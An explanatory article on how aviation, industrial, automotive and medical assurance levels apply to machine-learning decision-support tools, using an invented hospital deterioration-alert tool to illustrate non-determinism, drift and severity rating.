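# Assurance levels for AI decision-support tools whose outputs are probabilistic and change over time

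## What assurance levels, decision support and drift mean

An assurance level is a grade that engineers assign to software according to how badly its failure could hurt people. The grade determines how much checking the software must pass before anyone relies on it. Aviation, railways, car making, nuclear power and medicine all have such schemes, each with its own names for the grades. The schemes were developed for software that people write line by line and that behaves the same way until somebody edits it.

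Many tools that now advise doctors, pilots and military staff use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. These tools are sometimes wrong, and how often they are wrong can change after an organisation starts using them. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can set an assurance level for such a tool and keep that level valid.

### The basic terms

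Verification means checking, with evidence, that a thing meets requirements written beforehand. A shopkeeper verifies a scale by putting a one-kilogram test weight on it and reading the display. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines software verification in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) as objective evidence that the outputs of a phase of development meet all the requirements for that phase. Developers can get this evidence by testing the software or by inspecting and analysing its code. Validation means checking that the requirements suit the user's needs. A scale can be accurate to the gram, as specified, and still be useless to a pharmacist who weighs milligrams. Both kinds of checking could continue indefinitely, but "a developer cannot test forever", and the FDA lets the effort vary with the safety risk.

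Severity is how bad the harm from a failure would be, rated separately from how likely the failure is. A battery may be as likely to go flat in a television remote as in a smoke alarm, but only the smoke alarm's failure can lead to a death.

An assurance level sets how much verification a system needs, based on how severe its failure would be. A household roughly follows this idea when it tries a new remote once but tests its smoke alarm every month. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how civil aviation does this formally. The severity of a failure determines both a level, which sets how rigorous the development process must be, and a safety target, which is the highest acceptable rate of the harmful event. For a failure of "minor" severity, such as one that slightly raises the crew's workload, the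 target is one event per thousand flight hours. More severe failures require a higher level and a lower rate.

In conventional aircraft, however, engineers check the numerical target only for hardware and give software only an assurance level. The guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, on the view that programming mistakes should be found and corrected, whereas hardware can fail at random. This approach suits learned models poorly because some errors will usually remain no matter how careful the process was.

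A decision-support tool is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. For example, a route planner suggests a road, but the driver decides whether to take it. In medicine, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes software that informs or influences a professional's decision but is not meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Examples include warnings about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatments.

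US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate escalation of care remains a regulated device.

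### An invented hospital tool

Later calculations will use the following invented example. A hospital group installs a tool that reads ward patients' records and estimates each patient's chance of deteriorating (dying or needing intensive care) within 12 hours. When the estimate passes a threshold, the tool alerts staff, who decide what to do. The group sees 10,000 deteriorations a year. At installation the tool misses 1% of them, meaning it gives no alert in the 12 hours before. That is 100 patients a year, or about two a week. Some will come to no extra harm because a nurse notices anyway.

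*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real tool of this type, built from about 900,000 admissions and tested on nearly 1.8 million others at 21 hospitals. The FDA has cleared it for use. It calculates a new score whenever a new observation enters the patient's record, which happened a median of 46 times per stay in the test. At its moderate-risk threshold, it flagged 51.8% of the observations made within 24 hours before a deterioration, and 9.0% of its flags were right. At a higher threshold, 14.2% of its flags were right, but it flagged 38.6% of those observations.

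These percentages count observations, while the invented miss rate counts deteriorations, each of which needs only one timely alert to be caught. Counting by deterioration would therefore give the real tool a lower miss rate. Even so, a 1% miss rate is very optimistic, though it makes the arithmetic easy. The group size is more realistic. Churpek and colleagues put deterioration at up to 5% of hospital patients, so 10,000 cases a year would mean at least 200,000 admissions, about as many as the 21 hospitals supplied for a later test of the same tool on new patients.

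### A fixed model that is wrong on some inputs

Under Pai's definitions, a model is *static* if it does not go on learning in use, and a static model is *deterministic*, meaning that identical inputs always produce the same output. Its errors are therefore *systematic*. If the hospital tool fails to flag a certain record, it will fail to flag that record every time, so running it again does not help. For most learned models, then, a 1% miss rate does not mean that the tool misses each patient at random with a 1% chance.

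The probability comes from the inputs. Some patients' records fall where the model is right and some where it is wrong, and nobody knows which sort will arrive next. Pai defines the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

P(failure) = Σ w(*x*) · p(*x*)

Here w(*x*) is 1 if the model's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use. The model determines every w(*x*), while the hospital and its patients determine every p(*x*). Together, the p(*x*) values make up the operating profile, which describes the cases the tool is used on and how often each occurs. "Probabilistic output" in this sense means output that is correct only with some probability over that mix of cases.

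Suppose that 9,000 of the invented group's deteriorations occur in medical patients and 1,000 in patients recovering from surgery. The tool misses 45 of the medical cases (0.5%) and 55 of the surgical ones (5.5%), which together make up the 100 misses, or 1%. That 1% rate applies to this tool among these patients, but a hospital that treated only surgical patients could find that the same tool missed 5.5% of deteriorations.

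The real tool showed a milder version of this. Churpek and colleagues measured how well its score separated observations that preceded a deterioration from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.872 in one health system and 0.807 in another. The second system also had more gaps in its nursing assessments and breathing-rate records, though the researchers did not test whether the gaps caused the difference.

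A purchaser cannot calculate the sum, because nobody has a full list of the inputs or their frequencies. Testers instead estimate it from a sample, and the estimate is good only if the sample resembles the operating profile.

### A model that gives different outputs for the same input

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) classifies this random choice as intentional non-determinism. An operator can turn it off by having the model always choose the most likely token, a setting known as temperature zero.

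Outputs can still vary after that, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to how companies run their models. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers because of other users' requests on the server. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

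To measure how consistent language models' medical advice is, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four short cases to six models, five times each, in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. In one case, about whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer, some models reversed their recommendation in two of the five runs. The researchers had chosen decisions on which good clinicians differ, so a reversal was not necessarily an error.

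Stronger evidence comes from cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 54 difficult emergency cases three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 answers and rated 44 of them dangerous. Of the 324 case-model pairs, 34 produced at least one dangerous answer, and in 31 of those the model gave a safe answer to the same case in another run.

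One 76-year-old patient seemed to be having a stroke, but his blood pressure differed between his arms, which pointed to a tear in the aorta. Drugs that prevent clots can kill a patient with that condition. Two of the models that did best overall reasoned correctly in two runs but recommended such drugs in the third.

The 4.5% rate of dangerous answers is not a reliable estimate for other tools, because the cases came from one hospital, which chose them for their difficulty, and the models were general-purpose ones from 2025 that newer versions have since replaced. The finding that dangerous answers appeared in some runs of a case but not others is more informative, and three runs probably understate how often this happens. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a case in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all miss it.

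In Pai's formula, non-determinism means that w(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the chance of a wrong output on that input, so a tester has to repeat each case as well as vary the cases. Two versions of the hospital tool could both have a 1% miss rate but behave differently when rerun. The deterministic version misses the same 100 patients however often staff rerun it on the same records. If the other version has an independent 1% chance of missing any patient on each run, a second run would leave about one patient in 10,000 undetected. Real models lie between these extremes, since they fail more often on some cases than on others. Failures of the non-deterministic version are also harder to investigate, because the tool may work correctly when the investigator tries to reproduce the error.

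### A tool whose performance changes with time

A tool that is wrong on 1% of cases, or inconsistent between runs, can perform equally well for ten years. Drift is a change in performance after deployment because the tool's inputs, its users or the relation between its inputs and the correct answers have changed. An update is a deliberate change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or the software around it. Raising the alert threshold is also an update, and the figures for the real tool show how much this alone can change what it catches.

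Drift can occur even when nobody changes the tool. Suppose the invented hospital group opens a new surgical centre, and the next year's 10,000 deteriorations comprise 8,000 medical and 2,000 surgical cases. The tool still misses 0.5% of the medical cases (40) and 5.5% of the surgical ones (110). Total misses have risen from 100 to 150, and the miss rate from 1% to 1.5%, although no w(*x*) has changed. Pai acknowledges this problem for aircraft, where the miss probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

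Regulators have tended instead to distinguish AI systems by whether the model changes in use. In its roadmap for AI, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and wants different assurance methods for each. The agency holds that assurance for learned AI "can be performed as part of the system design and validation", as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Military and Aerospace Electronics reported that the FAA worries learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile. The distinction is sound but incomplete. A model that rewrites itself is in effect updating all the time, but the hospital tool is learned AI in the FAA's sense, and its misses still rose by half. The mix of cases a model receives can change even when the model is frozen.

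### The assumption that verified software stays verified

Assurance levels depend on verification staying valid over time, which is a reasonable expectation for ordinary software. The FDA observed in 2002 that software is not physical and does not wear out, and that it may even improve with age as people find and remove its defects. The danger comes from changing it. The agency examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. Under the FDA's rule, the maker must therefore establish again that the software is valid after any change, even a small one.

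The traditional approach can therefore handle updates, at least in principle, by checking the software again after each change, though this is a lot of work for a tool that changes every few weeks. It is much less useful against drift, because it relies on a change in the software to prompt a new check. In the hospital example, the code and version number stay the same, so nothing prompts one. The test report still gives a miss rate of 1%, while 50 more patients a year deteriorate without an alert.

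An unnoticed deterioration is also as dangerous to the patient in the second year as it was in the first, so the tool needs the same assurance level. But the hospital no longer has evidence that the tool meets it. Setting a level depends on the harm a wrong output could do, while keeping it valid requires fresh evidence, because the tool and the ward may both have changed since the tests.

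## How safety standards turn severity into verification effort

Civil aviation has a detailed procedure for setting the amount of verification based on the severity of a failure. The FAA defines the severity categories and probability limits in advisory circular AC 25.1309. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes guidelines for safety analysis (ARP4761) and for developing aircraft and their systems (ARP4754). Software developers follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed in 2011.

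### From a failure to a level

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, they list what the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do, and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current version of the circular, calls these outcomes failure conditions. Engineers also consider what could make each outcome worse, such as bad weather, or milder, such as a second system that does the same job. Losing several functions together can be dangerous even if losing any one of them would be harmless.

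One of Pai's examples is a decision-support tool that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are approaching a restricted area. The warning could fail to appear without the crew knowing, or it could malfunction. Both failure conditions have minor severity, partly because pilots already watch for the signs and the tool is an extra layer of protection.

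The severity of a failure condition determines its probability limit and the level of the software that could cause it. That level determines how many DO-178C objectives the developers must meet.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
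| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier crew workload, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The probability limit covers every combination of faults that could cause the failure condition. Engineers diagram these combinations in a fault tree and use it to divide the limit among the parts of the system. For the sign detector, the fault tree allows missed signs to cause a failure on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an average four-hour flight passes two signs.

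For catastrophic failure conditions, a low probability is not enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause one.

The limit of one in a billion flight hours comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore wanted all system faults to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. It assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion hours.

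The FAA still uses this figure because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, but the agency does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. The calculation also required an accident rate to divide up, so an industry that wants to copy the method needs to know how often its current practice harms people.

### What developers must do at each level

An objective is something developers must show, for example that the finished program satisfies its requirements. Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that developers can choose their own way of meeting an objective if the certification authority approves.

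Level C requires developers to meet 36 more objectives than Level D, the largest increase between levels. Level B adds seven more, and Level A adds two. These counts come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, and match other published summaries.

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument behind each level to explain what the extra objectives achieve. At Level D, developers show that the main software requirements fit the wider system's requirements, and that the program satisfies them. At Level C, they must also write and check more detailed requirements and a software architecture.

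Above Level C, much of the additional work is independent checking, which means that someone other than the author must verify an item. Rapita Systems lists 5 objectives that need independence at Level D, 8 at Level C, 21 at Level B and 33 at Level A. Other summaries give 2, 5, 18 and 30. The difference is three at every level, so the sources probably count three of the objectives differently.

Developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. They first write tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test has run. A gap may mean the tests are incomplete or the program contains a function that isn't in the requirements.

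Suppose the hospital tool had a handwritten rule that sends an alert if a patient's breathing is fast and oxygen is low, or if a nurse presses a button. The coverage requirements would be as follows:

- At Level D, developers do not have to measure structural coverage.
- At Level C, the tests must run every statement. One test that sends the alert would be enough.
- At Level B, every decision must also come out both ways, so developers need a second test in which no alert is sent.
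- At Level A, developers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. This takes at least four tests.

Engineers call the Level A criterion modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Holloway describes it as a compromise. The committee behind the standard wanted developers to explore all the logic in Level A software, but testing every combination was impractical. The hospital rule has only eight combinations, but a rule with 20 conditions would have more than a million. MC/DC could need as few as 21 tests for that larger rule.

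### Levels in other industries

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Unlike aviation's software levels, each SIL corresponds to a range of failure rates. The SIL also determines which development methods the standard recommends for the software.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure ranges for each safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 1 means it fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is called on, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means less than one per 100 million hours.

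The hospital tool's 1% miss rate would just fall within SIL 1 if engineers counted failures per deterioration. But the tool is in constant use, so the hourly limits would apply. It misses 100 deteriorations a year, or about one every 88 hours. If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, this rate would be more than a thousand times the SIL 1 limit. The hourly rate would also double if the number of patients doubled, even though each patient would be as safe as before. A rate per case is therefore a better measure for this kind of tool.

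Carmakers use ISO 26262, which combines three ratings: how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would matter (exposure), and how easily they could avoid the harm (controllability). The resulting levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. A failure that could kill someone receives Level D only if the situation is common and the failure would be hard for drivers to control.

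IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes:

- Class A software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable once controls outside the software have been taken into account.
- Class B software leaves an unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury.
- Class C software leaves an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

A missed deterioration can end in death, which suggests Class C, the strictest class, for the hospital tool. But if the hospital could show that nurses' routine checks made the remaining risk acceptable, the same tool would be in Class A, the least strict class under this standard.

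### Why aviation gives software a level and not a failure rate

RTCA warns in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", as Daniels and Tudor quote. Some summaries of the standard, including the one from Rapita Systems, print aviation's probability limits next to the software levels, so a reader could mistake the limit beside Level A, less than one failure in a billion hours, for the software's failure rate.

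One reason is that software errors are design errors, which developers can find and correct. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate by running many identical pumps until they break, but identical copies of a program all contain the same errors.

The FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* said in 1988 that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in software after development and testing. The 2024 version adds that engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively, but complex systems have too many possible states for this. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be.

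The other reason is that very low failure rates are almost impossible to measure. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous running. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods would need an impractically large amount of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

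Supporters of failure rates for software reply that nobody knows when an input that makes the program fail will arrive. Pai's formula and the use of statistical testing in IEC 61508 are both based on this reasoning.

Daniels and Tudor object that past success can be a poor guide to the future. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours, and then fail on 29 February 2020. They add that the results of a statistical test apply only to the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same operating profile. If testers find a failure and fix it, they have to start counting again.

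Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, took a position between the two in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, following a standard without measuring reliability may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

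The objection about the length of testing is strong for a rate of one in a billion but much weaker for the hospital tool. The group sees 10,000 deteriorations a year, enough to measure a 1% miss rate fairly well. The objection about changing conditions is more serious, since new patients or a new version could make last year's measurement outdated.

### Whether a higher level means fewer failures

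A higher level requires more verification, but engineers have disagreed for decades about whether it also means fewer failures. Critics say the standards are based largely on professional judgement. In *Software Safety*, McDermid describes the techniques at each level as "deemed appropriate" to reduce risk. Holloway found that the committee gave little explanation for its coverage requirements below Level A. It judged that running every statement was enough for Level C and that testing both outcomes of every decision was enough for Level B.

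*Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, says that developers show software is fit for use mainly by pointing to the standard they followed. This reasoning risks being circular, because it assumes that following the standard makes software safer.

Another criticism is that the strictest projects may only apply ordinary methods more heavily. *Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Academies, 2007) observed that developers of dependable systems did far more reviewing, documentation and testing than other developers, but used the same underlying methods. It concluded that these methods could not dependably produce the complex applications of the time.

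Defenders of the standard point to aviation's safety record. Holloway noted that no fatal accident on a commercial aircraft had been attributed to a software error, and that software had prevented many accidents. For example, systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground had nearly eliminated crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into terrain. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), a paper about the previous edition of the standard, reported that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure.

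Those statements predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to false readings from a sensor. The software followed its specification, which was unsafe.

Daniels had already described this pattern. In most of the incidents in a list compiled by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, the software had correctly followed requirements that turned out to be unsafe in some unforeseen situation. Very few seemed to involve software that failed to meet its requirements. Defenders of DO-178C can therefore argue that it does its job well, because its purpose is to ensure that software implements the requirements correctly. Other parts of the safety process have to ensure that the requirements are safe.

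However, the safety record does not show how much the standard contributed to it. Daniels suspected that aviation had relied on software less than people supposed. For example, when a failed sensor unit disturbed a Boeing 777 in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels also quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who thought that the standard was effective but that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism might also have contributed. Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening these strengths.

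The record also combines software of every level, so it can't show whether the levels differ. Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of even Level A software. The closest evidence came from Andy German, who used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft. He found no significant difference in anomaly rate between Levels A and B, but he did find differences between programming languages, with C the worst.

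German's result is weak evidence against the levels as a whole. An anomaly in the code may never cause a failure in flight, and the comparison covered only the top two levels. In the current edition, Level A has just two more objectives than Level B. Comparing Levels C and D would be a better test, because Level C has more than twice as many objectives as Level D.

Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another team would verify the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A. The researchers would then compare the defects found with the effort spent. Such a study could show which activities find the most errors, but not how many failures they prevent in service. Daniels preferred a study of in-service records, but doubted that the industry would release them or even had them.

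The available evidence supports aviation's safety process as a whole, but does not show how much safety each additional assurance level provides. A hospital that bought software verified to a high level would know that the developers had looked hard for errors, but could not work out the software's miss rate from the level.

### What the schemes assume about software

Some of this approach works as well for learned models as for ordinary software. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what a system is meant to do, regardless of how developers build it. Independent checking and careful records of each version are also just as useful. The difficulties arise in verifying the software itself.

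The aviation scheme assumes that people can write the requirements in full. Holloway explains that if the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them must be safe. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply such requirements.

A handwritten alert rule can meet this condition, because a doctor can specify exactly when the alert should appear. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for every patient record the hospital tool might receive, which is a reason to use machine learning. Developers can require the tool to miss no more than 1% of deteriorations, but a tester can't use that requirement to determine the correct output for a particular record, and has to wait to see what happens to the patient.

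Developers must also be able to trace each part of the code to a requirement. In a conventional program, they can match the lines that check a patient's oxygen level to the requirement those lines implement. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, and developers usually cannot match any single number to a requirement.

Structural coverage is much less informative for neural networks. The code of a typical network mainly multiplies and adds numbers, so one patient's record may run almost all of it. Developers could report full coverage without learning whether the tool is right about other patients. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, written for the US Navy, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) concluded that existing methods of analysis, such as MC/DC, cannot be used on a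 trained model. Developers would therefore probably be unable to complete the checks that the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires for an AI function at the highest criticality.

Another assumption is that developers can remove the errors they find. If a handwritten rule uses the wrong oxygen threshold, a programmer can correct that number without changing the rest of the program. Developers can retrain a learned model on the cases it missed, but this may change its answers for other patients. Some errors will usually remain, and an assurance level does not limit how many. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both an assurance level and a probability limit for learned components.

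Testers also rely on getting the same result when they repeat a test. A fixed, deterministic model provides this, but a language model may not, as the repeated emergency cases showed.

Finally, the schemes assume that the software and the conditions it was designed for stay the same unless somebody deliberately changes them. When a company modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA requires it to at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies. A model that keeps learning in use breaks this assumption, and a frozen model can break it too if the patients it is used on change.

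Daniels and Tudor use the example of the Ariane 5 rocket to show that conventional software can also fail when conditions change. Its engineers reused software from Ariane 4, although the new rocket followed a different flight path, and it was destroyed on its first launch. The engineers could have compared the new flight path with the limits of the old software. A hospital has a harder task because it cannot list in advance every change in its patients that would make the tool less accurate.

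## Rating the severity of a wrong output

Assessors can rate the severity of a wrong output by adapting aviation's hazard assessment. They name the decision the output informs, list the ways the output can be wrong, trace each error to the harm it could cause, and rate that harm.

Standards for AI may leave severity ratings to their users. ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole system, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* Medical researchers often skip this step too. The review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only 20% of the studies it covered analysed failures, and only one examined the risks to patients.

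### The decision and the possible errors

The hypothetical hospital tool helps staff decide whether someone should go to a patient's bed now. The same estimates could also help managers plan next week's staffing, where an error might lead to some overtime. At the bedside, an error could lead to a patient's death. Severity therefore depends on how the tool is used, and one model can need different assurance levels for different uses.

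Rating severity separately for each task is especially important for general-purpose language models. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes demonstrations of military assistants that search the literature, identify enemy units, propose courses of action and send commands to remotely piloted vehicles. A mistake in a literature search may waste an hour, while a mistaken command could kill people. The paper recommends limiting such a tool to a defined set of tasks, because operators will otherwise try it on tasks for which nobody has tested it.

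Once assessors have named the decision, they can list the possible errors. The hospital tool could fail in at least five ways:

- It misses a deterioration and gives no alert.
- It gives a false alert for a stable patient.
- It gives a correct alert too late for staff to act on it.
- It shows a figure that is too confident, such as a 2% chance of deterioration for patients whose real chance is 10%.
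- It invents something plausible. If a language model writes a summary to go with each alert, the summary could cite a blood test that the patient never had.

A single performance figure rarely covers all of these. The hypothetical miss rate counts a deterioration as caught if an alert appears at any time in the 12 hours before it, so even an alert ten minutes before a cardiac arrest would count as a success.

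Written output needs a more detailed list of error types. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* sorts the errors in AI-written medical histories into five types: omissions, unsupported additions, interpretations stronger than the evidence, reversals of a positive or negative finding, and facts filed under the wrong heading. It also grades each error as low, medium or high severity. Even a one-word error can matter, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" may lead to opposite decisions.

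### From a missed alert to a harmed patient

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the path from a fault to an injury into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's behaviour, the response of staff, the effect on care, and the harm. At the hospital, a gap in a patient's nursing records could make the tool's estimate too low. No alert appears, so the nurse visits other patients first. The patient reaches intensive care three hours late and suffers permanent organ damage.

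Staff can stop a wrong output from causing harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of the recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and reported no serious adverse events related to the tool. Counting harmful outputs would therefore have greatly overstated the number of injuries, although a trial of this size could miss very rare ones.

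For missed deteriorations at the invented hospital, a short formula can represent the chain:

Serious harm per deterioration = miss rate × chance that staff also miss it × chance of serious harm from the delay

Suppose the tool misses 1% of deteriorations, staff also fail to notice 20% of those, and the delay seriously harms 10% of the patients whom both miss. The probability of serious harm per deterioration is then 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. With 10,000 deteriorations a year, the group should expect missed alerts to seriously harm two patients a year.

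The group can also start from a safety target and work backwards. If it accepts serious harm in at most 1 in 1,000 deteriorations, the highest acceptable miss rate is:

0.001 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%

At that rate, the tool would miss 500 patients a year. Staff would fail to notice 100 of them, and 10 would suffer serious harm.

The tool's overall miss rate of 1% is well within the limit, but its 5.5% rate for surgical patients is not. If the other two figures are the same for these patients, serious harm would occur in 1.1 of every 1,000 surgical deteriorations. Before testing, the hospital needs to decide whether the limit applies to the average patient or to each group.

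The highest acceptable miss rate also depends heavily on the estimated share of the tool's misses that staff overlook. If that share is 40%, the limit falls to 2.5%. The hospital must estimate the share from patients the tool has missed, because a case that is hard for the tool may also be hard for a nurse.

False alerts can change one of the formula's terms, even though they do not appear in it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that clinicians accept fewer alerts as repeated notifications increase. A tool that gives too many false alerts could therefore make staff slower to respond to the correct ones.

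Assessors can also work backwards from the harm. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* starts with losses, such as injury to the patient or delayed treatment, and then identifies conditions that could lead to them. These hazards include clinicians relying on the tool too much or distrusting it too much. Assessors who start from a list of wrong outputs could miss the second hazard, because patients can also be harmed when staff ignore a correct alert.

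### Three ways to rate the same harm

After identifying the harms an error could cause, assessors can rate its severity by the worst credible harm, the expected harm, or the full distribution of how often each harm occurs.

The table compares these rules for three tools. It assumes that patients missed by both the tool and the staff stay longer if they avoid serious harm. The rival tool misses as many patients as the invented one, but the only harm from a delay is a longer stay.

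| Tool | Missed patients a year | No extra harm | Longer stay | Serious harm | Worst credible harm | Expected-harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool, 1% missed | 100 | 80 | 18 | 2 | Death | 6.5 |
| Rival tool, 1% missed | 100 | 74 | 26 | 0 | Longer stay | 6.5 |
| Invented tool, 5% missed | 500 | 400 | 90 | 10 | Death | 32.5 |

If severity is rated by the worst credible harm, the invented tool gets the same rating at both miss rates, even though five times as many patients suffer serious harm at the higher rate. Many medical tools would also end up in the highest category, because a determined assessor can usually imagine how a wrong output could lead to a death.

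Expected harm is each harm's severity multiplied by its frequency. The scores in the table use severity weights from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The weights are 0.25 for low-severity violations, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. With these weights, the invented tool and its rival get the same score at a 1% miss rate, although only the invented tool causes serious harm.

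The weights also imply that four longer stays are as bad as one death. If the hospital gave serious harm a weight of 10, the invented tool would score 24.5 and the rival would still score 6.5. A hospital that publishes only the score hides its choice of weights from readers. Rabanser and colleagues saw a related danger in averaging safety into their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They therefore reported safety separately.

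A full distribution keeps all this information, but its most important numbers, the rates of serious harm, are the hardest to measure. If the true rate of serious harm is two patients a year, there is about a 14% chance that a whole year will pass without one. A hospital could then wrongly conclude that the harm never happens. Somebody also has to decide how much of each harm is acceptable before the distribution can be converted into a level.

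Worst credible harm is the best of the three for choosing an assurance level. It stays the same when the miss rate or the mix of patients changes, so the hospital does not have to choose a new level each time. The distribution is more useful for setting safety targets because the hospital can set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

### When the output is free text

An alert either appears or does not, so assessors can work through the consequences of both. But a language model could recommend almost any drug at any dose, so there is no clear limit to how harmful its worst credible output could be. Assessors could therefore justify the highest severity rating for nearly any medical use of such a model.

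*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by making a finite list of actions for each case. The study used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Eight language models suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions, producing 17,278 options, with a median of 179 per case. The researchers then merged similar options, which left 4,249.

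Three physicians rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. They considered both the harm of taking a bad action and the harm of leaving out a good one. A grading program then matched each AI system's advice to the rated options.

Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice as given. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a hazard list covering only dangerous recommendations would miss most of them.

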